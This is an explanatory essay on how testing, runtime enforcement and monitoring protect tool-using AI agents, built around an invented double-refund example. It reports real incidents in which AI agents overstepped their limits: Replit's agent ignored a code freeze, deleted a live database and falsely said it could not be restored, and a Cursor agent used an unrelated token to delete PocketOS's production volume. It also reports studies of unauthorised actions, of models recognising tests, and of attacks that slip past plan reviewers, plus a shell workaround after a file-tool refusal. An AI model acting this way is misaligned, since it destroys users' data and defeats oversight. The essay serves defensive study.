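# What happens when an AI agent lacks testing, runtime enforcement or monitoring

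## The three layers and what each supplies to the others

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling software tools over several steps. A tool call is one request to one tool, such as to read a file, pay a refund or delete a record. The model writes the request, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then writes the next request. Definitions differ in their details. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on the term. It instead lists common features, which are some independent planning, and action over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires that an agent keep state from one turn to the next and change its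 environment, through tools or through messages to other agents.

Three layers usually protect an AI agent. Pre-deployment testing runs the agent on prepared tasks, including hostile ones, and can find faults before the agent gets real users or systems. Runtime enforcement uses a mechanism outside the model to allow, block or hold a tool call before it takes effect. Behavioural monitoring records what the agent does and examines the record so that a person or program can respond. It works on what has already happened, and it can reveal patterns that no single call would show.

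These protections matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent's mistakes can cause harm without a person acting on them. A reader may check a chatbot's wrong answer about a shop's refund policy before relying on it, but when an agent calls a payment tool with the wrong amount, the money moves before anyone sees the mistake. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but with an agent that has tools it can lead to stolen data, unauthorised code execution or irreversible changes. The paper cites EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Agents can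 also cause harm without an attacker. IMDA's examples range from appointments on the wrong date to the deletion of a production codebase, the code that a live service runs on.

### A refund agent that sometimes pays twice

In an invented example, an online shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. It has three tools, which let it read orders, pay refunds and send email. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions open to an agent, and separates tools that only read from tools that write. Only the refund and email tools change anything, and this agent has no tool for taking back a payment or an email.

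The payment tool sometimes times out, meaning its reply does not arrive within the time limit. The agent's one fault is that it then repeats the request. Suppose the shop owes a customer $40. The payment service sends the money, but the confirmation comes too late, and the agent receives an error that does not show whether the payment went through. The agent repeats the request, this time the confirmation arrives, and the customer has $80. The agent then sends an email confirming a refund of $40.

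Nothing in the email looks wrong, and neither call looks wrong on its own, since the customer had a valid claim and the agent is allowed to pay refunds. Chu observes that attacks on agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, even when no single action is objectionable. The double refund caused harm in the same way, though no attacker was involved.

### Finding a fault, stopping an action, seeing a pattern

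Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test as giving a system an input and grading what comes out. The guide focuses on automated tests that need no real users. It separates the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and every call it made, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A tester who graded only the refund agent's final email would pass it every time, because the fault is in the payment records.

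The guide also contains a sample test for a support agent handling a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, pay no more than 100 and send a confirmation, and at the end the ticket must be resolved and the refund processed. The test is only an illustration, but it doesn't count payments, so an agent that paid twice could pass. To catch this fault, a tester would have to build a payment tool that times out on purpose, then check that the order has exactly one payment. The tester would also have to repeat the task, because a model's output varies from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials passes three in a row only about 42% of the time.

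Enforcement works regardless of how the agent's prompt, the standing text that describes its job, is worded. A gate in front of the payment tool keeps its own list of the payment calls it has let through, and holds a second call for the same order until someone has checked whether the first payment went out. The shop could also add an instruction to the prompt never to refund an order twice, but this would only influence what the model writes. It would help little in this case, because after a timeout the model has no sign that a first refund exists.

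Anthropic draws the line in the same place in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent. The surrounding software enforces permission rules; instructions in a prompt shape what the model attempts and leave unchanged what the software allows. Users can write three kinds of rule. Deny rules block a call, ask rules hold it for a person's approval, and allow rules let it through. The software checks them in that order and the first match decides, so a narrow permission cannot make an exception to a broad ban. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a paper that treats agents as a kind of operating system, takes a hard line on the alternative: a policy in prompt text offers no guarantee, and only a defence outside the model can be one that the agent can neither bypass nor alter. (Being outside is necessary for that, and it is not sufficient.)

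A gate can also block a harmful action without identifying its cause. In describing a classifier for agents' actions, Anthropic lists four causes of harmful ones: an agent that oversteps its authority while trying to finish the task, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model that pursues a goal of its own. The company writes that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Testers and investigators, however, need to know the cause because the repair depends on it.

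Monitoring is the least precisely defined of the three terms. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as any type of measurement and applies the term once a system is at least partly in operation. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which range from whether the system still works as intended to its effects on society at large. For an agent that can spend money, it also helps to divide monitoring into recording, checking, alerting and responding. The shop records every call with its order number, amount, time and result. A nightly query checks the record for orders with two payments. If it finds any, an alert goes to a person with the authority to switch off the payment tool, who does so and asks for the money back. A shop that stores its logs but never queries them completes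 only the first step. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, says that monitoring can limit the impact of a failure if each alert triggers a predefined response.

All of that takes time, so monitoring will rarely save the first $40. Its advantage is that it can reveal patterns across many calls. One double payment looks like a glitch, but several, each just after a timeout, suggest a common cause. A monitor that can hold a call before it takes effect is doing enforcement, even if its vendor calls it monitoring.

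### What passes between the layers

Qi and colleagues describe four tiers of assurance for agents: work before deployment, training, controls at runtime, and analysis afterwards. Training changes the model and can make bad calls rarer. The other three tiers correspond roughly to testing, enforcement and monitoring, and the survey describes what they supply to one another as well as how they divide the work. Each of the three layers supplies something to the other two, so there are six such links.

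| From | To | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Enforcement | Rules: which calls to allow, block or hold |
| Testing | Monitoring | A picture of normal behaviour to compare with live use |
| Enforcement | Testing | A smaller set of possible actions to test |
| Enforcement | Monitoring | A record of refused calls |
| Monitoring | Testing | New test cases from live failures |
| Monitoring | Enforcement | Corrections to rules that are too loose or too strict |

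Testing teaches developers what the agent does when a tool malfunctions, which helps them decide what a gate should block. According to Qi and colleagues, the work before deployment produces the threat models, operational constraints and test suites that the later tiers depend on. If the shop's developers tested the agent with a payment tool that times out, they would see the second payment and could then write a rule allowing only one refund per order unless a person approves another.

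The same test runs also provide baselines. Anthropic lists response time, cost per task and error rates among those a team gets from a fixed bank of tasks. If the refund agent makes one payment call per approved request in testing, a live average noticeably above one is worth investigating. Monitors can also check assumptions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends that an agent that writes a program also write monitors for each important requirement and each assumption behind the program, because a broken assumption may undermine the case for the program's safety before anything visibly fails. One assumption behind the refund agent is that the payment tool replies in time, so a monitor that counts timeouts could raise an alert before the agent has paid anyone twice.

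Enforcement reduces the amount of testing needed. The refund agent has no tool for changing prices, so nobody needs to test what it would do with one. The size of the reduction depends on the kind of rule. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower deny rule leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls, so testers still need to check whether the agent responds to a refusal by stopping, asking a person, or looking for another way to do the same thing.

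Refusals can also reveal problems that don't appear in the shop's accounts. No money moves when the gate blocks a payment, but the gate's log records the attempt and the rule that stopped it. A rise in held second payments suggests that the payment service has slowed down. Blocked emails to addresses that belong to no customer would suggest something worse, perhaps a prompt injection hidden in a refund request.

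Monitoring supplies information for both testing and runtime enforcement. Rao and colleagues say one reason to measure systems after release is that real use yields signals for building mitigations, developing new systems and testing before deployment. They consider pre-release tests valuable but inherently limited, because testers run them mostly in controlled environments that cannot reproduce the variety of real interactions. Anthropic recommends that a team with no tests start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, which teams with a live product can find in their bug tracker and support queue. Each double refund the shop discovers can become one of these tasks, which the developers run again after every change to the agent.

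Corrections can loosen a rule as well as tighten it. Suppose the shop adopts its rule of one refund per order, and customers who return two items from one order in separate parcels begin to complain. The log shows that a held call led to each complaint. The staff change the rule to one refund per returned item, and the developers add a two-parcel order to the tests. Qi and colleagues say that stricter runtime policies reduce catastrophic risk but may block harmless unusual cases. Without live evidence, the shop would have to guess where to set the limit.

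Researchers have studied the individual layers more than what each supplies to the others. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on validating agentic systems, finds that most work on monitoring specifies local safeguards, and that no full stack yet connects requirements, simulation, runtime evidence and material for auditors.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. The phrase comes from the military, where a commander who expects the front line to break prepares further positions behind it. Nuclear engineers adopted it for the overlapping equipment and procedures that protect the barriers between radioactive material and people. Computer security adopted it too, for instance by running antivirus software on each workstation even though the firewall already scans for viruses.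 *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) applies it to agents on the grounds that an agent is part language model and part traditional software, and inherits the security problems of traditional software.

The best-known picture of this idea, now called the Swiss cheese model, comes from a 1990 account of accidents in complex systems by James Reason of the University of Manchester. Each defence is a slice, and its weaknesses are holes that change in size and position. Harm gets through when holes in all the slices briefly line up. Some weaknesses are latent and can lie unnoticed for months. At the shop, the lack of any test with a slow payment tool is a latent weakness, and the second payment is the active failure that gets through. Critics think people apply the model too broadly, and by itself it gives no probability that the holes will line up. Anthropic applies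 the model to agents in its guide to testing, but the slices there are all ways of finding faults, from automated tests to reading transcripts, and none of them blocks a call.

Qi and colleagues argue that protections for agents are "complementary, not substitutable". Controls on an agent's actions cannot fully neutralise poisoned information that entered earlier, and an agent that handles its inputs well still needs limits on what it may do. This is a good argument against dropping a layer because another one is strong, but it doesn't show how much harm any given layer prevents. Chu goes further, with a theorem that a control in one part of an agent has zero detection power against an attack localised in another. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that leave traces in two places.

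Adding a layer can also do damage. Kim et al. warn that one mechanism may inadvertently weaken another, and they ask for coordinated design across the whole agent. For example, if the refund agent's gate returns the same error message for a held payment as for a timeout, the agent will keep retrying and fill the log of refused calls with repeats, in which a real attack would be hard to spot.

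## Without pre-deployment testing, live use becomes the test

Suppose the shop releases its refund agent without first testing it on any prepared tasks. The fault with slow payments is still there, but it can only show up on a real order. The shop learns of it when someone reconciles the accounts, because customers who receive an extra $40 are unlikely to report it.

### How many tests it takes to find a fault

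The number of tests needed depends mainly on how often the fault appears. Call that frequency p. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one test finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the payment service times out on 1% of refund requests and the agent always repeats the payment when it does, so the probability p that a request triggers the fault is 0.01. Fifty tests then have about a 39% chance of finding the fault, 100 tests have a 63% chance, and 299 tests have a 95% chance. A shop that skips testing has the same 95% chance of hitting the fault within its first 299 live requests, which arrive in less than a day at 10,000 requests a month.

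| How often the fault appears | Tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time for the same number of live requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 22 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 months |

For rare faults, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by p. After 299 passes, the developers can say that a fault as common as 1 in 100 would probably have appeared, but they can't say that the agent has no faults.

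About three of the first 299 customers would receive a double refund, at a cost of $120. If somebody notices on the first day, finding the fault this way probably costs less than the developers' time. If nobody looks until the end of the month, about 100 double payments will have cost $4,000. A fault that deletes the order database would be unacceptable even once.

The formula holds only if the test tasks resemble the live ones, one run does not influence another, and the grader recognises the fault. If the practice payment tool always replies at once, a fault triggered by slow payments has a p of zero in the tests, and even 10,000 passes are no evidence that the agent handles slow payments correctly.

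The wording of a test can hide a fault in the same way. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something outside the job, such as deleting the only copy of a password file. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. In these paired scenarios, Claude Code went outside the job in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. Real users seldom write such statements, so a tester who adds one to every prompt may be testing an easier job than the agent will get.

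### Rules and alarms without test results

The shop can still check calls to the payment tool before they run. But its staff don't know that the agent repeats payments after a timeout, so they write rules against the mistakes they can imagine, perhaps a limit of $200 per refund. If the agent pays a $40 refund twice, the rule allows both payments because each is under the limit.

Even the right rule may fail if nobody has tested it. Suppose the staff allow only one refund per order, and the gate compares order numbers as text. If the agent writes "10482" in its first call and "#10482" in its second, the gate lets both through. One test with a slow payment tool would expose this. Without that test, the rule is first tried on real payments.

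Broad rules are hard to set by guesswork because the same kind of action can be right in one situation and wrong in another. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other seven went too far, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Spending, sending and deleting each included both required and excessive actions, so a rule that blocked all spending would have stopped purchases the user needed, while a rule that allowed it all would have let the excessive ones through.

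Monitoring also suffers, though less visibly, because its alarms have no baseline from testing. If the shop treats its first live month as normal, its baseline is an average of 1.01 payment calls per refund, which already includes the fault. An alarm set 5% above that average won't go off while the fault stays at its usual rate. A tighter alarm might go off whenever a few more customers than usual have paid with two cards and need two legitimate refunds. The shop has no principled way to choose between these thresholds. In a test, the developers know the correct number of payments for each task, so they can tell whether a common result is also correct.

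### What a prepared test can do that live use cannot

After a double payment in live use, the shop has only one faulty order to examine, and it can't recreate the failure because the payment service has since recovered. In a test, the developers can repeat the timeout as often as they like, change one thing at a time, and see whether the second payment disappears.

They can also make rare conditions common. If timeouts affect 1% of requests, 299 ordinary tests are needed for a 95% chance of finding the fault, but a payment tool that times out on purpose needs one. Even if the agent repeated the payment after only half of all timeouts, five forced timeouts would find the fault with a probability of 97%. And the money is imaginary, so the developers can restore the accounts and start again. (This assumes that the test environment really is isolated; tests have themselves caused harm when it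 was not.)

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how programming agents respond to vague instructions. They chose 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, and tied each to a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. They wrote each task in 32 versions, making 2,208 prompts in total. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they named its target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared and production systems (two levels).

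A script rebuilt the same starting conditions before every run. The tests used real versions of simple tools and mock versions of services that were too heavy to run every time. A program then compared the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else.

Across five combinations of agent software and model, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all scored runs, either by acting on the wrong object or by doing more than the task needed. In many runs they took no action. Among the runs in which they did act, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%. (The paper's abstract gives this second range as if it covered every run.)

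Vague targets caused most of the problems. When the prompt named its target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and within scope. When the prompt used the vaguest references, such as "the old one", only 8.6% were. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

These figures come from a stress test and are not accident rates. Only one version in 32 was the fully explicit baseline, the agents never had to wait for a person's approval, and the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer the strongest. The figures are useful for showing where an agent needs a gate. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 16.0% of runs on tasks that managed software releases, but in 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure. Ji and colleagues treat the infrastructure figure as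 a trend because it covers few tasks, and they recommend human approval for this kind of work. Without such results, a developer would have to guess which tools are dangerous.

Newer models also act beyond what users have authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 on 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases. Each model ran every task with two reasoning settings and three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made no overall difference. The tasks differ from those of Ji and colleagues, so the lower rate doesn't show that agents have improved.

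In one of the tasks, a user asks the agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account, then reports the correct fix. A test that graded only the fix would pass this run. Of the completed runs, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action. Tests made up only of attacks would also miss much of the problem. In matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues recorded unauthorised actions in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressures but no attacker.

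### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, while he was still developing his app. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

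Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. He had reminded the agent of the freeze many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway. The development version and the live app used the same database. Lemkin's team had never expected that and, in the account, accepts some blame for it.

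The agent then falsely wrote that the data could not be restored. Lemkin posted on 18 July that Replit's rollback had worked after all (reproduced by LatestLY), but Fortune (2025) reported that he had recovered the data manually. The Stack was sceptical of the whole affair and thought Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim about the rollback too readily.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He said the company had begun to separate development and production databases automatically and was working on staging environments, where developers try a change before it goes live. NDTV reported that he also promised a refund, a postmortem and a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risk to their code.

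Replit first released the separate databases as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Tessl, a software company, later reported that the planning mode was available. According to *Development and production databases*, part of Replit's current documentation, the agent can read production data through a copy but cannot change it. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the user publishes the app and approves them. Before that, the user can try the app on a temporary copy of the production environment.

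Older apps took longer to fix. Previously, a user who copied an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's post. The documentation still explains how to check whether a published app shares a database with its development version.

Runtime enforcement was also missing. The code freeze was only an instruction to the agent, and SaaStr says that Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. But the shared database meant that every experiment ran on live data. With a separate database, the same commands would have destroyed practice data, and Lemkin would have learned that the agent could ignore a freeze before any customer record depended on the freeze.

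### How many agents have published safety tests

Nobody knows how many agents reach users untested, because most developers publish little about their testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count, based on public information about 30 prominent agents up to 31 December 2025. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. The index found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents and documented such testing for only three. Four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

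The count covers only what developers published, and a developer may test thoroughly and publish nothing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. They also chose widely used products, mostly from large companies, so small developers could be better or worse. The count also leaves out anything released in 2026. Still, it shows that a shop choosing among these 30 agents could seldom have learned from public documents whether anyone had tested its choice for safety.

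The shop probably can't rely on tests of the underlying model alone, even though nearly all of the 30 agents use a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. Qu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, inside different agent software and found that the rate of out-of-scope actions ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. Most of the difference came from the software around the model, including how readily it stops to ask the user. From a safety report on the model alone, the shop couldn't know where in that range its agent would fall.

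### Some testing in production is unavoidable

Even with pre-deployment testing, some faults will appear only in live use. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audited three sets of safety tests for agents across 12 environments and found that they left more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns untested.

Public incidents point to a similar gap. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public disclosures about AI agents. Of these, 92 were failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those led to real harm. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a suite of 1,054 test cases that all involve an attacker and together cover three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. A developer whose agent passed every case would have learned nothing about failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that a collection of public reports can't show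 how often agents fail.

Pre-deployment testing can also miss rare faults. It takes about 30,000 ordinary tests to have a good chance of catching a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests, and few small shops will run that many. An agent that passes a test may also behave differently later.

All of this concerns the faults that remain after testing, and it doesn't justify leaving customers to find the common ones. Testing with a few hundred prepared tasks can remove most 1-in-100 faults, and forced timeouts and similar techniques can expose some of the rarer ones. The shop then has to find the rest through live use, which it can introduce in small amounts. Qi and colleagues give guidance on release gating, which means using measured results to decide whether an agent may go forward. The same principle works after the first release, with results from real requests.

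### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent receives copies of real requests, with all their variety, but its actions have no effect. The shop's staff go on handling refunds as before. The agent reads the same orders and writes the payment calls it would have made, and a program records those calls without carrying them out. At the end of each day, someone compares the agent's proposed refunds with the ones the staff paid.

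Shadow running depends on enforcement. Something outside the model must intercept every call that would pay money or send an email, and return an imitation of the tool's reply. If this fails, the agent and the staff both refund the same customers, causing double refunds on a larger scale than the original fault did. Shadow running also depends on monitoring, because it produces only a record of proposed calls, and the shop learns nothing from that record unless it compares it with what the staff did.

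Shadow running is also poor at finding wrong reactions to the consequences of the agent's own actions, although it is good at finding wrong decisions about real requests. The refund agent's fault, for example, appears when a real payment is slow, but the shadow agent makes no real payments. Unless the developers add timeouts to the imitation payment system, the agent could run in shadow for a year without once repeating a payment.

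Observing those reactions requires live work, and staged release provides it in small, monitored steps that can be reversed. The shop might give the agent 1% of refund requests, then 10%, then all of them, and return to the previous step if something goes wrong. The formula shows how long each step should last. One per cent of the traffic is 100 requests a month, which gives only a 63% chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault. If the agent has such a fault, the shop therefore has a more than one-in-three chance of seeing a clean month and moving on without finding it. To raise the chance of seeing the fault to 95%, the shop must stay at the first step for 299 requests, which takes about three months, or start with 3% of the traffic and finish in one month. On average, that step produces three double refunds, costing $120, compared with about 100 double refunds in a month of full release.

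Here too, ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the limits that keep the step small. It has to decide which requests the agent receives, cap what the agent can spend, and remove the payment tool when someone orders a return to the previous step.

Monitoring determines whether the step finds anything. In the formula, p is how often a fault appears and someone recognises it. If the nightly check for double payments catches only half of them, a 1% fault counts as 0.5%, and the first step needs 598 requests instead of 299. If there is no check, the effective frequency is close to zero because customers who were paid twice don't complain, and the shop would mistake three months without a reported fault for a passed test.

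Reversibility is the hardest part to arrange for this agent because it has no tool for taking back a payment or an email. The shop can return to an earlier step, but that won't recover money it has already sent. During the first step, the shop could hold the agent's payments and confirmation emails for a day so that the nightly check runs before any money leaves. Customers would wait a little longer for their refunds.

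## Without runtime enforcement, mistakes are carried out unchecked

Suppose the shop has tested its refund agent and runs its nightly check for double payments, but nothing checks the agent's calls before the payment tool carries them out. Every payment call the agent writes takes effect. Testing has made some bad calls rarer, and the nightly check finds the others only after the money has gone.

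### What a passed test leaves open

By the fault-finding formula, it takes about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that appears once in 100,000 requests. The shop gets that many live requests in two and a half years. A gate in front of the payment tool that holds any second payment for the same order will hold a duplicate caused by such a fault, even if nobody has seen the fault before.

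The formula also assumes that requests arrive at random, whereas an attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, tested agents that write a plan, review it for danger and stop if the review flags any. One kind of attack added a harmful step to the plan, with a note assuring the reviewer that the step was safe. This attack failed in all 118 runs when its wording was fixed. When the attacker could try eight versions and keep the best, the same kind of attack evaded the defences in 58.9% of cases. The second experiment was small, with 87 cases across several kinds of attack, but the gap is wide enough to show that passing tests against known attacks may be weak evidence that an agent can resist an attacker who adapts.

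Testing also gets harder as an agent gets more tools. Kim et al. rate agents on seven kinds of flexibility, including whether the developer or the model decides the order of actions, and whether the tools form a known list or can be anything. They conclude that more flexibility generally gives attackers more opportunities. It also gives testers more to cover. An agent that makes five tool calls has 243 possible sequences with three tools and 3.2 million with 20, not counting different amounts or addresses. If a tool can run any command on a computer, testers can't list all its uses. Without enforcement, the tests have to cover everything the tools permit, including things the job never requires.

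### Models that recognise a test

A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly. Covert behaviour became rarer, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested, as *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) points out. The researchers also edited the models' written reasoning, adding and removing passages about being tested, and this changed the rate of covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

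Models released since then still recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a March 2026 Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research benchmark, guessed it was being evaluated and named the benchmark. It also cites the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, which reports remarks about being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. That figure counts only what the model wrote. When researchers ask frontier models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, the models do much better than chance, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

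It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2026 work in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely. It also cites an experiment on open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, in which inserting or deleting such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers. Developers therefore don't know how much to discount a good test score. A gate avoids this problem because it applies the same rule to a payment call whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

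### Detection with no way to stop the agent

Wang also measured how much a reviewer's warnings help when nothing acts on them. He kept the reviewer the same and changed only whether the software stopped the run when the reviewer raised a flag or logged the flag and continued. Wang inserted harmful steps into plans for 50 tasks, such as handling email, files and personal finances. The attacks succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the software only logged the flag, and in 10.8% when the flag stopped the run. On a set of 200 tasks, the rates were 58.0% and 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded in that set when flags stopped the run came from one model whose flags the software could not parse. The stricter setting wrongly stopped only about 2% of harmless tasks.

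The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The attacker could write directly into the agent's plan, which few real attackers can do. Attacks hidden in tool results succeeded in only 1.8% of runs, even when nothing acted on the flag. Wang's theory also predicts that almost every attack will succeed without enforcement, but fewer than half did in the main experiment. Still, he examined five common agent designs and frameworks, including LangChain and AutoGen, and found that all treat the reviewer's output as advice.

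The shop's nightly check has the same limitation as the logged flag. It finds about three double payments a night, but only after the payment service has sent the money. If the person who receives the alert can't switch off the payment tool, the next night's check will find about three more.

Even a stop command may not work. *Ring-0 by Default* tested how three programming agents stop a background task, in five runs each. Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task, but the process kept running. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the right process every time. Some actions also finish before anyone can stop them.

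### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a programming agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder published his account the next day, when the data still seemed lost.

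Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. To do so, it looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent one command, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later the production volume was gone, apparently with its backups.

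Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned against this sort of action. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted because it is just more output from the same model. The rule the agent quoted is more useful. It forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a database volume is not a git command, so the rule could help only if the model applied it beyond git.

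Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. By Crane's account, Cooper replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests, and no test blocked the token's access to the volume.

Railway had a protection that would have helped, but it covered only the website, which people normally use, and the agent went through the API. A customer who deleted a volume from the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account.

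The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, though he conceded that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab describes control where a token works, while Crane wanted limits on what it can do. A token confined to staging could not have touched production, but one confined to production, where a company would manage its live domains, might still have been able to delete the volume.

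Reports also conflict about whether the lost data was recovered. Crane first wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were, and he spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the missing months. Both companies later contradicted this. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster, and Abdelwahab explains that the API call had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

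Cooper said the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Crane, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The 30 minutes do not include the wait before they spoke, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover anything.

Railway then added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. The delay works without anyone having to judge whether a deletion is a mistake. If it had been in place, PocketOS itself could have undone the deletion, even with the same model, token and wrong guess.

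### The three requirements for a reference monitor

In computer security, a reference monitor is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. James P. Anderson set out three requirements for one in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. The monitor must check every access, the program it governs must not be able to alter it, and the monitor must be small and simple enough for people to verify that it is correct. *Ring-0 by Default* uses these requirements to judge protections for agents, and they can be extended to human approval.

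| Protection | Always invoked | Tamper-resistant | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | No; the model may ignore them | No; text from an attacker can override them | No; their effect depends on the model |
| Filter that is itself a model | Yes, if every call passes through it | In part; it reads text that the agent wrote | No; nobody can prove its judgement in advance |
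| Permission limits | Only on the routes they cover | Yes, if the agent cannot edit them or find a stronger key | Yes, if the rules are few and exact |
| Human approval | Only if every risky call reaches a person | Yes, if the approved action is the one that runs | No; attention varies |

Railway's 48-hour delay failed the first requirement, because the API offered a way around it. *Ring-0 by Default* found the same weakness in a programming agent. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the user's project folder, but that limit doesn't apply to the shell, a tool that runs general commands. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

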